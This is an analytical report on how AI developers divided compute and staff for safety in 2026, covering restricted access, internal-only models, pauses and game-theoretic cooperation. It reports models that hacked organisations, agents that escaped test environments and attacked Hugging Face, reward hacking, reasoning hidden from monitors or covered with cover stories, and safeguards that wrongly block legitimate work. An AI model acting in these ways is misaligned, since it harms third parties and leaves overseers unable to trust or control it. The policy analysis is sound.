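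### OpenAI's 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI made the best-known promise about safety spending. It set up a team called Superalignment to study how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves, and promised the effort "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years". Ten months later, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received anything close to that. About six people familiar with the team's work told him that senior managers had routinely refused its requests for extra chips. OpenAI didn't respond to his questions. By then, both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned, and OpenAI had disbanded the team of about 25 and reassigned its members.

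One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had explained to the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the computing in the fourth year. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, which summarises a New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at 1% to 2%. That would have broken a promise of 5% a year, but not a promise of most of the computing in the fourth year. However, the figure is third-hand, and OpenAI disbanded the team long before any fourth year.

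Even if OpenAI had kept the promise in full, the team's share of the company's computing could have fallen sharply. The 20% applied only to computing the company had secured by July 2023, which was a fixed amount. Suppose that amount was 100 units and the team received its 20 units evenly over four years, or 5 a year. If the company used 50 units in the first year and 500 in the fourth, the team's share would drop from 10% to 1%.

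OpenAI has since said that it upholds the commitment. It may be counting safety work elsewhere in the company, although the original announcement tied the computing to the new team's work.

Leike partly blamed competition. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. An internal quarrel may also explain part of the shortage. Five of the sources said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman as chief executive and Altman returned within days. Without Sutskever, the team had nobody senior enough to argue successfully for its share. A sixth source, however, said the team had been short of computing power from the start.

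Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to Leike by promising rigorous testing. They emphasized models then in development much more than theories about controlling future ones. A company that changes its priorities this way can spend the same total on safety while cutting the research least relevant to its next product.

### What the 2026 figures can show

Anthropic's accounts indicate how large a safety budget could be but don't give the actual amount. The Indian Express reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025. One percent of the 2026 figure is about $90 million. If Anthropic had doubled its spending on computing for safety between those two periods, safety's share of the total would still have fallen by almost half.

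Staff numbers are also incomplete. Mint reports that Anthropic had revenue of $6.6 million per employee over twelve months. It took in about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026 alone, so it must have had more than 5,000 employees. Calculating the share who do safety work would also require the number of people in safety jobs, defined the same way each year.

Headcount may be a worse measure of effort than it used to be. The average Anthropic engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, with Claude writing most of it. An engineer with plenty of computing power for agents can probably do far more than one without, so a safety team could gain staff and still fall behind if capability teams got most of the chips.

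Outsiders know less about developers' computing than about their staff. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists computing among the areas where AI companies' disclosures have major gaps. The average company's score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates such disclosure, rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025.

### Grades from outside reviewers

Without budget figures, some organisations grade what companies do. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the *AI Safety Index*. For the 2026 index, seven researchers and governance experts reviewed evidence on nine companies, gathered up to 3 June 2026. They considered 37 indicators in six areas, and two of these areas appear below beside the overall grade. Risk assessment covers mainly testing. Existential safety, which concerns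 catastrophes that could threaten humanity, covers each company's strategy, internal monitoring and support for research.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Existential safety | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | F | F | Yes |
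| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | F | No |
| xAI | F | D- | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F | F | F | No |

The grades are a poor substitute for spending figures. None of the 37 indicators measures budget, staff or computing, although the survey did ask about safety teams. A company can raise its grade cheaply by publishing a whistleblower policy, but it gets no credit for an expensive test that it keeps secret. Another indicator records whether a company endorsed a public statement on superintelligence, which costs nothing. The five companies that answered the survey also have the five highest grades, which may be because careful companies are more open, or because being open makes a company look more careful.

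Still, large differences are hard to explain by openness alone. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. xAI's owner, SpaceX, can pay for one, so lack of money is an unlikely explanation. The three companies that lead the market also have the three highest grades, so a company can evidently sell a lot and still do more for safety than others do. Competition could still be harmful, because all three might do better without it, and none got more than a D+ for existential safety.

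### The staff Anthropic moved in 2026

In August 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. On 30 November it announced that it had already transferred dozens of technical employees and was now moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Those already transferred came mainly from the teams for pre-training (the long first stage of training), reinforcement learning (a later stage that rewards wanted behaviour) and inference, and now work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards.

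Together the moves involve roughly 300 people, or about one employee in twenty. Anthropic has doubled the number of people doing such work if there were 300 before, but increased it by only a fifth if there were 1,500. Some of the August work doesn't belong in a narrow count of safety spending, because keeping a service online mostly benefits its paying customers.

Anthropic probably gave up more per person in the November moves than in the August ones, because engineers who train models are scarce and it lost some of their work on new capabilities. But it had just put off training its next model until January, so the pre-training team had less urgent work to leave behind. If these people return when training starts, they will have worked on safety for a couple of months. Capabilities may not suffer much either. METR recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do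 well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI.

#### Incidents, customers, law or employees?

Hacking incidents are an obvious explanation for the August moves. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations, which the company discovered by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI had admitted to a similar attack nine days earlier, and that Meta and Google disclosed their own by mid-September. But customers had also been refusing Anthropic's newest models because of its rule on stored prompts, and pressure from customers could explain the privacy and reliability work even without the hacking.

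Anthropic has partly denied that incidents played a role in November. Amodei wrote that the training delay was "not due to any safety or security incidents" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). His denial covers the delay but not the transfers. It also rules out a new emergency more clearly than it rules out the influence of the summer, when four large developers found that their models could break into other people's systems. It would be surprising if those findings had no influence on where Anthropic put its engineers.

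Customers are a less likely cause of the November moves, because they can't easily see better alignment or monitoring. By contrast, Anthropic benefits directly from protection against theft, so even a developer with no concern for the public would want much of the security work it reports. The company says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems and built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

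No law appears to have required either set of moves, but Anthropic would like one that requires such work from everyone. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says the company's voluntary steps demonstrate its belief in the legislation he proposes. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to obtain rules that would protect it from competitors. The article also includes a reply from the economist Alex Tabarrok, who says that companies usually capture their regulators slowly and in private, whereas people are arguing about AI rules in public. Whatever the motive, a developer that has already paid for safety work has less to lose from a law that makes its rivals pay too.

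Employees may influence developers' spending on safety more than customers do. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. He is not a neutral source, and he gives no figures. But skilled researchers are scarce, and they can judge safety work that customers never see. In 2026 Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives.

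### Does competition limit the spending?

Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and cost it revenue, as a programmer's blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, points out. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus as a whole plays down how much Anthropic would pay for safety. A month later, after Anthropic had sold the shares, Amodei wrote that the company had given up revenue or much of its commercial lead "at many points". Both documents can be accurate, but each emphasizes what its intended readers would welcome.

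Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the November announcement. Tech Trenches notes that the index company MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced some funds to buy them. The rise therefore can't show that investors welcomed the extra safety work, but it does suggest that they didn't expect great harm from it.

In models where companies divide a fixed budget between speed and safety, every dollar for one comes out of the other. But in November 2026, Anthropic had just raised about $81 billion in its public share sale, so it could have hired more safety staff without taking money from anything else. It still moved people from its training teams to safety work, presumably because it couldn't quickly hire others as good. OpenAI's Superalignment team was short of chips because other teams wanted the same ones. Competition therefore seems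 to restrict safety work mainly by limiting the experienced people and computing power available for it, and a developer with plenty of cash can still neglect it.

The 2026 moves show that a leading developer can shift some of these people to safety while its rivals keep releasing models. They are weak evidence of how many it could shift, because Anthropic moved about a twentieth of its staff in a year when its revenue was growing very fast. A company that was losing customers might not have moved anyone.

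### What developers would have to disclose

Developers could publish the missing figures without collecting much new data. OpenAI already divided its computing among teams every quarter in 2023, and every company keeps payroll records. A useful disclosure would give the staff, money and computing for each of the four kinds of safety work, as totals and as shares of the company's total. Work that also improves the product, such as training models to follow instructions, would need its own line so that readers could include it or leave it out. The company would also have to keep its definitions the same from year to year, or restate the old figures when it changed them.

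An accountant could check payrolls and computing bills, but couldn't easily tell whether a project called alignment research was really product development. Evaluators working inside the company could check that if they could read project plans and talk to staff. They could also count how often managers refused a safety team's requests for computing, which spending totals don't show.

Developers could reasonably object to publishing everything, because rivals could learn a good deal about their plans from exact computing figures. They could instead publish the share of their computing that goes to safety and give the totals to a regulator in confidence. If a developer again promised 20% of its computing to safety, it could state how many chip-hours it would provide each year and what work would count towards the promise.

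## Restricted access and internal use in place of general release

A developer can limit access to a finished model without shelving it. It can sell the full model only to a few vetted customers, or sell everyone a version with some abilities switched off and keep the full version for vetted customers. It can also use the model only for its own work. Developers did all of these in 2026.

### What a seller gains and gives up

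Restricted access brings in some revenue, and the seller may be able to charge more. *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic charged $125 per million output tokens for Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered to selected users earlier in 2026. That is about three times the price of Fable 5.2. If a million tokens cost $10 to produce in either case, the seller would keep $115 at the higher price and $30 at the lower one. It would then earn the same from vetted customers as from the general public if the vetted customers bought 26% as many tokens.

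A short list of customers might manage that if it included the largest ones, since five customers supply a quarter of Anthropic's revenue. But they would probably buy less at triple the price, and the more powerful model may well cost more to run. Some of the customers the developer turns away will go to a rival and stay there. A developer that is short of computing power loses less, because it can use the chips to serve customers of its older models.

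The seller learns something from its vetted users, though a small group will miss rare faults. If a fault affects one user in 10,000, the chance that any of 500 vetted users will encounter it is only about 5%, whereas about 100 of a million ordinary customers would. Security specialists who are searching for faults will do better than these odds suggest.

Restricted access mainly gives the seller control. Because requests pass through its own or a partner's computers, it can check users' identities, monitor what they do, switch off particular abilities and withdraw the model. With open weights, a developer could check the identity of everyone who downloads a copy, but it would then have to trust all of them forever. If 1,000 organisations each had a 0.1% chance of leaking their copy, the chance of at least one leak would be 63%, and a single leak is enough for the developer to lose control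 of the model. By contrast, if a criminal steals a password to an AI service, the seller can close the account.

### The cases of 2026

| Model | Limit on access | Who wanted the limit | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Selected users only | Anthropic | Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale and kept the later Mythos models for vetted users |
| GPT-5.6 | "Trusted partners" only | The US government | General release on 9 July |
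| Claude Fable 5 | Suspension after general release | The US government | Anthropic restored access on 1 July |
| GPT-6 Astra | Strongest cyber abilities for vetted users only | OpenAI | A programme for wider defensive use |

Of these limits, the one on Astra probably turned away the fewest customers, because most people don't need a model that can break into computers. Rediff reports that Astra got a perfect score on a public test of exploiting known security flaws and found two previously unknown flaws in a separate internal test. OpenAI delayed parts of the release by several weeks to build stronger protections. It planned to offer the most advanced cyber features to vetted users first and some defensive uses more widely, through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

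OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might still slow or stop ordinary customers' legitimate work by mistaking it for misuse, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anthropic, by contrast, responded to complaints about refusals that week by saying that its new models would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often.

The two limits that the government wanted covered whole models, and customers had no published rule for estimating when the limits would end. In June, investors and executives told Axios that they wanted rules instead of case-by-case decisions (*AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026). Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, said it was hard to build "when there's a moving target". Siméon Campos, who founded an AI startup, pointed out that under rules, developers might tune their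 models to pass whatever test the government chose. Restricted access also raises a question of fairness. Companies on the list of trusted partners get weeks of use that their competitors don't, so whoever draws up the list gives them a commercial advantage.

By September, the three leading sellers all restricted access to something. Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted users in cybersecurity and biology, and Google offered Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber only through a programme called Fairwind. Each seller loses less business by restricting access when the others do too, because a customer refused by one can't simply get the same abilities from another.

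Restricting access to a model only delays the spread of its capabilities. Models that anyone can download have recently trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average. If the lag is similar for cyberattack capabilities, restricted access gives defenders roughly four months to find and repair flaws before attackers have a similar tool. That may help a good deal, but only if the vetted users spend the time on repairs.

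### Models that stay inside the company

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its staff were heavily using an unreleased model, which it called Model 2, for coding, agentic work and generating data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company saw a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks and had no plans to sell the model. Anthropic said it routinely trains exploratory versions that it doesn't intend to release, and did not give safety as the reason for withholding this one.

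The same risk report shows that even the developer may know little about such a model. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of misaligned behaviour in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". It was also less confident than before in its assessment of Model 2, because its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in ability.

#### What staff told Axios in November

On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most capable internal models. It cited more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. Some employees wanted to keep future models for internal use only, some wanted to stop training new ones, and others thought the problems could be fixed.

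Parekh's summary of the article describes two technical worries. The first is that in reinforcement learning, a more capable model is better at finding ways to collect the reward without doing the task properly, which can include getting around its own safety rules. The second concerns the written reasoning that developers read to check what a model is doing. The sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a cover story to satisfy the people monitoring them.

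An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", as quoted in IBTimes UK's report on the Axios article. The spokesperson also said the company might hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. OpenAI pointed to its new safety requirements.

Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story but can't show how common the fear is. Anthropic alone has more than 5,000 employees, and people who are worried have more reason to call a reporter. The accounts of hidden reasoning matter more than the number of sources, but outsiders can't check them without access to the models.

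Parekh suggests that staff see a different technology from the one most customers use. One research run at Anthropic used 31 million tokens in about 36 hours, which would cost roughly $1,250 at $40 per million tokens. A customer who used a $200 monthly plan to its limit would get about 3 million tokens in the same time. This gap is a fair reason to think that ordinary subscribers won't soon see what alarmed the staff. It is much less reassuring about misuse, because criminal groups can afford a run of that size.

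Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that one approach under consideration would limit access to enterprise, scientific and mathematical applications. In the strictest version, a developer could run the model itself and give the customer only the answer. Something close to this already happens in mathematics, where an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of problems, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Other people can check a proof without access to the model, which isn't true of most of what customers buy.

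### Dividing the computing between customers and research

A developer that keeps a model in-house must decide how to use the chips that would have served customers. Anthropic's accounts give some idea of how it divides its chips between uses. The figures come from *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* by Tom's Hardware, which estimated the last two rows.

| Anthropic's spending on computing | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
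|---|---|---|
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free users, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

Paying customers therefore got at most 27% of the computing in the first half of 2026, compared with at most 44% a year earlier, even though Anthropic said that demand consistently exceeded its available computing. Each dollar it spent on serving customers brought in $6.84 of revenue. If the extra customers had paid at the average rate, moving $100 million of computing from research to customers might have brought in about $680 million.

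This is the best available evidence that Anthropic puts research ahead of immediate sales, but it isn't conclusive. Serving each customer also became cheaper, which lowers the share of costs that goes to serving customers even if no customer gets less service. The evidence also doesn't show whether Anthropic is motivated by its mission or by profit, because, as Mowshowitz reads the filing, research is also how Anthropic hopes to earn money later.

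The share of its computing budget that a company spends on research and development can change quickly. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites estimates that OpenAI's share was about three quarters in 2024 and about half in 2025.

#### Who should give up computing for safety?

Gan asks whether a developer that wants more computing power for safety research should take it from customers or from capability research. He uses the same imagined period as in his paper on racing developers. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Capability research gets 50% of the computing power, customers get 45% and safety research gets 5%.

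Taking computing from customers doesn't change any of the dates, but taking it from capability research causes a delay. The delay is limited because the pace of research in Gan's equations depends on the square root of the computing used, so halving research computing cuts the pace to 71% of what it was. With a fixed stock of chips, the period would last 7.5 months longer. Because the stock doubles every six months, the slower developer has more chips by the time it reaches each later stage, and the delay is 4.1 months.

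Delay gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, but it also prolongs exposure to the dangers of each stage and makes customers wait longer for better models. Weighing these effects, Gan finds that capability research is the better source of computing for safety work when it uses more than about 64% of the total. He notes that at least 73% of Anthropic's computing spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, and concludes that, on those figures, the computing for safety should come from research.

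Anthropic may be much closer to Gan's threshold than this suggests. The 73% includes free users, and without them the figure is at least 66%. Anthropic has also estimated, from rough labels covering a single week, that about 6% of its research computing went to safety. Subtracting that leaves at least 62%, part of which is internal use that may be unrelated to research. Gan accepts that the true share could be below his threshold. The threshold also depends heavily on how quickly extra computing loses value to customers, which he assumed rather than measured.

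His equations are more useful for showing what might happen if a developer stopped selling. If it moved all of its customers' computing to capability research, which would then have 95% of the total, the period would shrink from 18 months to less than 15, and the chance of catastrophe would rise from 75% to 81%. If it instead left customers with about 4% and gave the rest of their share to safety, the period would still last 18 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 31%. These probabilities rest on a scenario and aren't forecasts, but they illustrate how keeping a model from customers can make the world less safe if the developer uses the spare chips to build the next one faster.

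In his paper on racing, Gan points out that a shared limit on capability research would free computing power for customers, who would get more use of existing models but wait longer for better ones.

Gan takes the supply of chips as given, but a real developer has to pay for them. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from recent models. It could keep one of them in-house and rely on revenue from the others, but if it withheld every new model for a year, it would probably have trouble paying for its computers.

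### Does keeping a model off the market make it safe?

Serious incidents in 2026 happened during testing and training, not while customers were using the models. In some of them, Fortune (2026) reports, OpenAI and Anthropic models broke out of test environments and entered real computer systems. A developer can't avoid such incidents by refusing to sell a model, because testing the model requires running it. Refusing to sell a model also doesn't prevent someone from stealing it.

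Internal use has its own dangers. While an agent that works for an insurer may be able to damage the insurer's files, one that works for its developer may be able to change the training data, tests or safeguards for the next model. A fault could then carry over into later products before anyone noticed it.

Keeping a model in-house also means that fewer people can notice its problems. Customers noticed that GPT-4o flattered them and complained that GPT-5.6 deleted their files. Outside researchers argued publicly over Astra in September, when reports suggested that some of its reasoning happened in internal calculations that people can't read. Rediff quotes Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, who called this "the single worst development for AI security and safety to date". He asked OpenAI to publish more about the design and let outsiders assess it. OpenAI's chief scientist,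 Jakub Pachocki, answered that the change was more limited than some reports implied, but conceded that reading a model's reasoning was a fragile way to monitor it and was getting worse. If OpenAI had planned to keep Astra in-house, it might never have had to answer. Evaluators working inside the company could replace some of this scrutiny, but only if they can see the models that staff use and can publish what they find.

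The case for withholding a model is strongest where the danger comes from its users. Suppose one person in 100,000 would use a powerful model for a serious crime. Among 20 million customers, that would be 200 people, and safeguards that stopped 95% of them would let 10 through. Among 5,000 employees, there is about a 5% chance of even one such person. Criminals can also share ways around the safeguards, so the 95% rate may not last long after a general release. Outside scrutiny is a poor reason to release a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, since testers can check for that ability without the model going on sale.

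Selling a model also creates more chances for an accident. If a model does something dangerous once in 100 million tasks, a billion tasks for customers would produce about ten such events, while 50 million tasks inside the company would produce an average of 0.5. Even so, one event involving an agent with access to the developer's training systems could be worse than all ten customer events combined.

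Withholding or restricting a model is most effective against misuse, provided nobody steals the model. It helps much less with a model that cheats on its tests or hides its reasoning, because the developer's own staff will still use it every day. The technical worries that employees described to Axios concern this kind of behavior. They are equally good reasons not to sell such a model and not to let it write the company's code.

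## Slowing down alone, on condition, or by common rule

If a developer's own staff can't trust its newest model, the developer may have to build the next one more slowly as well as keep the current one from customers. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed work for several weeks and asked for rules that would slow their rivals too.

A developer can hold back in three ways. Under unilateral restraint, it waits whatever its rivals do. This needs nobody's consent, but the developer bears all the disadvantages of waiting. Under conditional restraint, it promises to be careful only while its rivals are, or to slow down if they do. It gives up little until it has to act on the promise. Under a common rule, it accepts an agreement or a law that binds every company it covers, which removes the advantage of hurrying, but only for those companies.

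### Two games that look alike

Two developers each choose between taking care and hurrying. The table gives one company's payoff, and its rival faces the same figures.

| | Rival takes care | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Company takes care | 10 | 0 |
| Company hurries | 12 in a prisoner's dilemma, 8 in an assurance game | 4 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a company does better by hurrying no matter what its rival does. In the assurance game, or stag hunt, it prefers to take care if it is sure its rival will too, and hurries only for fear of being left behind. Choi and colleagues' game of early release was a prisoner's dilemma when the head start was worth 10 and an assurance game when it was worth 5.

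How sure must the company be? Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three worked at OpenAI, give a simple rule. Let *p* be the chance that the rival takes care. The company's payoff is *a* if both take care, *b* if it is careful alone, *c* if it hurries alone and *d* if both hurry. It should take care if

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

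In the assurance game above, this requires *p* to be more than two thirds, but in the prisoner's dilemma no value of *p* is high enough.

Each term suggests a way to encourage care. Outside evaluators who confirm that a rival is careful raise *p*. Customers who come back after a delay raise *b*, and liability lowers *c* and *d*. If a disaster at one company would ruin the others too, *d* is already low. Better information may be enough in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma somebody has to change the payoffs. A penalty of 3 for hurrying would reduce the 12 and the 4 to 9 and 1. The dilemma then becomes an assurance game, in which the company takes care if *p* is above one half. With a penalty of 5, the company does better by taking care whatever the rival does.

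Askell and colleagues leave open how bad the problem will be among AI developers. They expect close competition to make it worse, since a small gain in speed then decides who is ahead. Repeated interaction should help, because a company that stops cooperating can expect its rivals to retaliate next time. The leading developers are nearly level and compete again every couple of months, so both effects apply.

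Executives' statements can't show which game the companies are in, because in both games a company would rather have everyone careful (10) than everyone hurrying (4), and so has a reason to call for a common rule. A better test would be what a developer does once it knows that its rivals have slowed down, but no developer has yet been in that position for long.

Whether a developer would slow down if it were sure its rivals would too probably depends on the length of the delay. If the delay is another six weeks of testing, and most customers would return afterward to a developer that waited, releasing first gains little. But in a year's halt to research on AI that could build its own successors, a company that expected the winner to take nearly everything would be tempted to resume work even if it were certain that the others would keep to the halt.

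### Delays that companies chose for themselves

OpenAI's pauses followed an incident in July 2026, when about 1,200 of its agents escaped from a test environment and hundreds of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, according to Axios. It released Astra in September, then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models to do safety and security work. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says this came at "a real competitive cost". On 28 September the company halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and that the company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour.

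Customers did not wait long for a replacement. Reuters reported that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, 17 to 47 days later. OpenAI gives no figure for the cost of the delay. A developer whose agents have just attacked another company also has self-interested reasons to stop, such as lawsuits and worried customers.

Anthropic's delay is a better test of restraint, because Amodei says no incident caused it. On 30 November he announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by then. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its existing models stay on sale (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier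 Claude model pretraining to January*). Smaller research projects also continue, and according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei concedes that they will make up some of the lost time.

He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If METR is right that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, six weeks in late 2026 brought about as much improvement as twelve weeks in late 2025. Pretraining takes place months before a model goes on sale, and Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 only three weeks before the announcement, so any sales lost to the training delay will be lost in 2027. The pause in releases could lose it customers sooner if a rival launches something better in the meantime.

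Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, to $106.45 according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). This is weak evidence that investors reward caution. A change to a stock index forced some funds to buy, and the shares had been trading for only eleven days, too few to establish a normal day's movement. By Scripps News' figures, the company's value had already fallen from $2 trillion on its first day of trading to about $1.3 trillion. The announcement also contained several pieces of news, so an investor who disliked the delay might still have bought because Amodei was asking Congress to slow Anthropic's rivals as well. Isolating the effect of a delay would require many such announcements and subtracting each day's movement in other AI shares.

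#### Did Google carry on?

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. The site mainly reposts other people's articles, so it is a poor source for the exact number. But Google released a model in November, within days of releases by Anthropic and OpenAI, so it was not holding back all its models.

The dates are weak evidence of how Google responds to restraint, because all four releases came before Amodei announced the delay. OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is slightly more informative, because it became public on 28 September and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon two days later. Business Today reported that Google restricted access to Argon at first. But Google was unlikely to reverse a planned launch in two days, so what it does in the first months of 2027 will be better evidence.

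### Promises that depend on rivals

Several developers have policies that depend on what their rivals do. In one of the earliest, OpenAI's 2018 charter, the company said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. Askell and colleagues cite this as a step companies can take against a harmful race.

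Later clauses mostly allow companies to do less. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the company could lower its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed. It would also have to publicly disclose the adjustment, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Under Google DeepMind's vaguer framework of the same year, the company's adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

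Anthropic had originally pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Its policy of February 2026 dropped that pledge, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Since the best models have been nearly level, a developer can almost always say that it has no significant lead. Four months later Anthropic made a promise in the other direction. It wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers did so "in a verifiable manner", as quoted by Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

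| Clause | Condition | What the company would do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | A careful rival is close to AGI | Stop competing and help |
| OpenAI's framework, 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Possibly lower its own requirements, within limits |
| Google DeepMind's framework, 2025 | Others don't adopt similar measures | Possibly not adopt them either |
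| Anthropic's policy, February 2026 | It has no significant lead | Not pause |
| Anthropic's statement, June 2026 | Other leading developers verifiably slow down | Expect to slow down too |

If five developers each have a clause that lets them take less care when a rival does, one reckless release gives the other four an excuse to relax, and each one that relaxes strengthens the excuse for the rest. OpenAI's conditions limit this by requiring it to stay more protective than the rival, but OpenAI alone judges whether it has met them.

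A promise to slow down if others do can't start such a slide, but it may never take effect. If five developers each sincerely promised to slow down once the other four had, all five would carry on at full speed. They could avoid this by signing a promise that binds them all at once, but that would be an agreement between competitors, with the legal problems that brings.

Anthropic's delay in November went further than either of its 2026 texts required, since the company acted without a clear lead and without waiting for its rivals. But the delay was only six weeks. Felstead quotes Anthropic as doubting longer pauses by one company because they would change which company leads without creating the public deliberation it thinks is missing. He also recalls that no developer paused after a 2023 open letter, signed by tens of thousands of people, asked every developer to stop training for six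 months.

### Proposals to slow everyone

In July 2026, employees of the leading developers published a letter describing "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. If that description is accurate, a developer that slows down alone will usually not do so for long.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed a way out on 12 September. He argued that a pause would have been pointless in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out an attack, so that researchers could have learned little from them about such dangers. Current models do these things and can be studied. An extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could therefore greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. By pacing he means giving companies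 time to align and safeguard each model and outsiders time to check the work, while training continues. He set out three steps:

1. Each leading developer gives outside evaluators the access that an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He wrote that some of this would need government support.
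3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify it.

The evaluators matter most in an assurance game, where they raise *p* by letting each company learn whether the others are keeping their word. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, they would only confirm that every company was hurrying. They could still help if the game is repeated, because a company must detect that a rival is hurrying before it can retaliate.

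On 29 September President Trump signed a White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them, according to the Associated Press. Trump called the accord morally binding, but NDTV Profit reported that it is voluntary and that no court can enforce it. It sets no penalty for hurrying, so *c* and *d* do not change. The audits could raise trust between the companies if rivals saw the findings.

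#### What Amodei and OpenAI want in a law

In his second essay, of 30 November, Amodei calls for legislation because he doesn't think voluntary steps will spread far enough. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) lists the proposal's five principles as risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing. The risk assessments would also cover models that a company uses only internally. Under the pacing principle, the law would block the training or sale of models above certain capability levels unless safety and security had improved to match. States could set stricter rules, and companies that obeyed the law could still be sued for harm they had carelessly caused.

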